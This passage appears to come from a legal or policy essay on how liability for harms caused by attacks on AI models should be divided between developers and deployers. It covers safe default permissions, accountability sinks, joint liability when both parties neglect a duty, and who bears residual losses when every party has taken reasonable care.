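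The developer or platform could instead build the limits into the product as safe default permissions. If this cost $2 million a year, it would replace $40 million of separate spending by 2,000 deployers, and it would save money overall for any developer's product with more than 100 customers. The developer could then prevent the harm most cheaply, even though deployers control the precaution. The defaults would suit some customers badly, so deployers would need to be able to change them. A deployer that removed a limit without a good reason could fairly be held liable for the resulting harm.

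### Duties that each party leaves to the other

Sharing a duty between several companies can mean that none of them carries it out. Saeri and colleagues call this an "accountability sink". They want developers and governments to keep primary responsibility while other parties add layers of protection. The disputes that CoSAI wanted to end carry this risk, since each company may be right to blame the other.

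If the law requires the deployer to set permission limits and the developer to train and test the model, neither can excuse its own omission by pointing to the other's. If both fail, letting the victim collect full damages from either company would mean the victim is paid before the companies argue over their shares. This rule should apply only to companies that neglected a duty of their own, because a careful developer could reasonably object to paying for a bankrupt deployer's carelessness.

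Liability is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. In the worked example with 2,000 deployers, attacks still cause $20 million of harm a year after both precautions are in place. Neither the developer nor the deployers skipped a precaution worth its cost, so under a negligence rule the victims bear the whole loss. Control gives no basis for deciding who should pay for harm that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost. The better reason to charge the companies is that they profit from the assistants and can spread the cost across their customers, while a patient whose records leak can do neither.
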